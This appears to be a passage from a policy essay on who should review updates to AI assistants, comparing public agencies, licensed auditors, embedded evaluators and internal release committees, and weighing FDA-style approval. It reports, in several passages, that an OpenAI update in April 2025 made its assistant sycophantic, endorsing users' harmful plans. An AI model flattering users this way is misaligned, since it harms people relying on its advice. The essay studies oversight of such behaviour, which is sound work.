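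Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Laws modeled on it would also overlook gradual harm to users. A federal duty seems unlikely soon. After the November 2026 elections, podcast host Rob Wiblin judged in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin favors regulation but still expects a strong standalone law to be difficult to pass.

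### Four possible reviewers

If a law did require review, lawmakers would have to choose who does it.

| Reviewer | Access | Speed | Independence | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Months, if it works like the FDA | Strong toward the company, weaker toward politicians | Can block or withdraw an update and impose fines |
| Licensed private auditor | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Days to months | Weak if the company chooses and pays the auditor | Can refuse approval; others must act on it |
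| Embedded outside evaluator | Close to that of staff | Hours to days | At risk from daily contact with staff | Mostly publicity, unless a law adds more |
| Developer's release committee | Complete | Hours | Very weak | Can stop an update before release |

A public agency has the strongest powers but would struggle to keep pace with updates. The regulator McGarry and colleagues interviewed said that approval procedures do not keep up with routine software changes such as security patches and better training data. Agencies that do all their own reviews also have to compete with companies for AI experts. If a developer submitted an update every month and each review took 142 days, the median for FDA clearance in 2025, nearly five updates would be waiting at once.

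Private auditors can hire more easily, but they are not always quick. In the EU, private firms called notified bodies review medical devices on behalf of regulators. González and colleagues report that in July 2023, only seven of 35 firms surveyed could offer an audit within a year. New rules had required manufacturers to have all their existing products certified again, and there were too few firms to do it. Requiring reviews of every assistant could cause a similar backlog.

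The greater concern about private auditors is who pays them. SB 813 lets verifiers accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. They also cannot assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the past 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These rules address direct conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

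Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his remark and a possible remedy from the governor's experts. State officials, rather than companies, could assign auditors to evaluations and revoke the licenses of those who lost their independence, so a developer would gain nothing by looking for a friendlier auditor.

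An evaluator embedded in the company can see things that a visiting auditor would miss. In April 2025, an embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have read the chat channel where, according to three employees, staff discussed the new model's sycophancy, and might have seen how the test results compared with the testers' doubts. But someone who works alongside the engineers for a year may come to share their view of which risks matter. It would help to rotate evaluators regularly, have an outside organization employ them, and give them the right to publish without the company's consent.

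The developer's own committee knows the product best and can stop an update within an hour, but it answers to managers who want the update released. OpenAI's testers could raise their unease about GPT-4o during the release process, but the company went ahead because the user numbers looked good. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

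Because the reviewers have different weaknesses, a plan could divide the work among them. In the running example, the developer's committee would run the registered tests on the February version and decide whether to release it. An auditor assigned by the state would run the hidden conversations within a day or two and receive the daily counts. An embedded evaluator would check that the developer tested the same version it released. The agency would authorize the plan at the start, rule on changes that need re-review, such as a proposal to train on user ratings, and punish violations. It would then handle a few decisions a year from each developer instead of twelve or more.

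This arrangement works only if the auditor can temporarily stop an update without first persuading the agency. Otherwise, a harmful version could stay in service for weeks. The developer should be able to appeal quickly, because an auditor can be wrong, or too cautious for fear of being blamed.

### What developers have accepted

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Newsom's executive order then asked experts to consider making on-site verifiers compulsory, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Two leading developers evidently accept access that would have seemed intrusive a few years earlier, but that access does not give evaluators a right to stop a release.

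On September 29, six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and adds no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to receive their reports.

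These layers resemble the review structure a change plan needs. The board committee is especially useful because an auditor who finds that wrongful endorsement has risen could report to people who do not run the product. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to set the standards themselves. The accord mainly covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. It also covers models' "alignment", which could include sycophancy if a company interpreted it that way.

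Both commitments let outsiders look at a company's work, but neither lets them set a limit that the company cannot change. A developer that publicly announced a change plan would take on somewhat more legal risk, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their products. If a developer promised to keep wrongful endorsement below 13% and secretly let it reach 20%, that might count as deception. The developer could avoid the problem by withdrawing the promise before the update.

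### The debate over FDA-style approval

People have proposed for years that AI models should need government approval, as new drugs do. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, examined the FDA's history in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). One of its main points is that the FDA's control over entry to the market makes companies produce information that would not otherwise exist. For AI assistants, approval could also give regulators access to test results that companies keep private. OpenAI has never published the results of the user test it relied on for its April 2025 update, and an approval process would have required it to hand them over.

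A change plan reduces this benefit. IMVARIA did not have to send the FDA its results before releasing the new version of Fibresolve, and the public learned of them because the company chose to publish them. A plan for assistants would therefore have to require developers to file their test results with every update, including updates that need no approval.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants a license based partly on the results. They argue that a simple version would be a poor fit for the most advanced AI models. Regulators would have trouble defining the product, and nobody knows enough about the possible harms to say which experiments would reveal them. Harm can also reach people who don't use the model, and many companies may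 help build and run one product.

The doubts about unknown harms apply less to sycophancy than to catastrophes. Wrongful endorsement occurs in 10% of the test conversations in the running example, so a developer can measure it before release, but nobody can run an experiment on a disaster that has never happened. Current laws nevertheless concentrate on catastrophes, which are harder to test for. Registering a complete configuration as the baseline partly solves the problem of defining the product, but only if one company controls the whole assistant.

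The most common practical objection is that review is slow. Suppose the June version would cut wrongful endorsement from 10% to 7%. If 100,000 people a week describe harmful plans, a 142-day wait would mean about 60,000 more wrongful endorsements. Skipping review also carries a risk, because an update that raised the rate by three points and stayed in service for a year would cause about 156,000 more. A plan avoids most of the delay by letting listed updates go ahead once they pass their tests. It helps much less with new base models, which developers now release every few months and which would still need re-review.

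The objection is strongest for urgent safety fixes, because a developer whose assistant has started giving dangerous advice should not have to wait for permission to stop it. The sample list of changes addresses this objection by allowing the developer to block a dangerous type of answer immediately and run the tests afterwards.

Approval also tends to favor large companies. A developer needs roughly the same number of test conversations whether it has a million users or a billion, so the cost per user is much higher for a small one. A plan saves the most for companies that update often and have staff to write the application, and these are usually large. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as SB 53 exempts those below its $500 million revenue threshold from some duties. But a companion app with modest revenue may have very dependent users, so a threshold based on the number of regular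 users, or on use by minors, would work better for regulating sycophancy. The reviewer could also give small developers the test conversations and the judge model at little or no cost.

Critics of approval also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Experts on AI policy are few and move between jobs. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state's Office of Emergency Services. A reviewer would have to hire from the same small group of experts, though these moves do not show that any of them was biased.

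A plan makes one form of regulatory capture harder, because a friendly official cannot quietly let an update through at 5 points once a 3-point limit is public. Companies would instead press the agency while it sets the limits, and a lenient limit could then apply to every update made under the plan for years. Publishing the draft plan for comment and giving each plan an expiry date would limit the damage, although companies usually have more time and money for comments than users do.

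In the United States, free speech law may be the hardest obstacle. The First Amendment makes courts especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that they do. The First Amendment can also limit reporting requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

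A state agency that decided what an assistant may tell people about quitting their jobs would invite such a challenge. A plan is easier to defend if the developer writes it and receives some benefit in return, because the state is then mainly enforcing the developer's own commitment. The defense weakens if the agency can reject a plan until the developer adopts the agency's idea of good advice. A rule limited to a short list of plainly dangerous actions, such as abruptly stopping prescribed medication, would stand a better chance in court than a general duty to give prudent answers, but it would give no legal protection to the woman who wants to resign.
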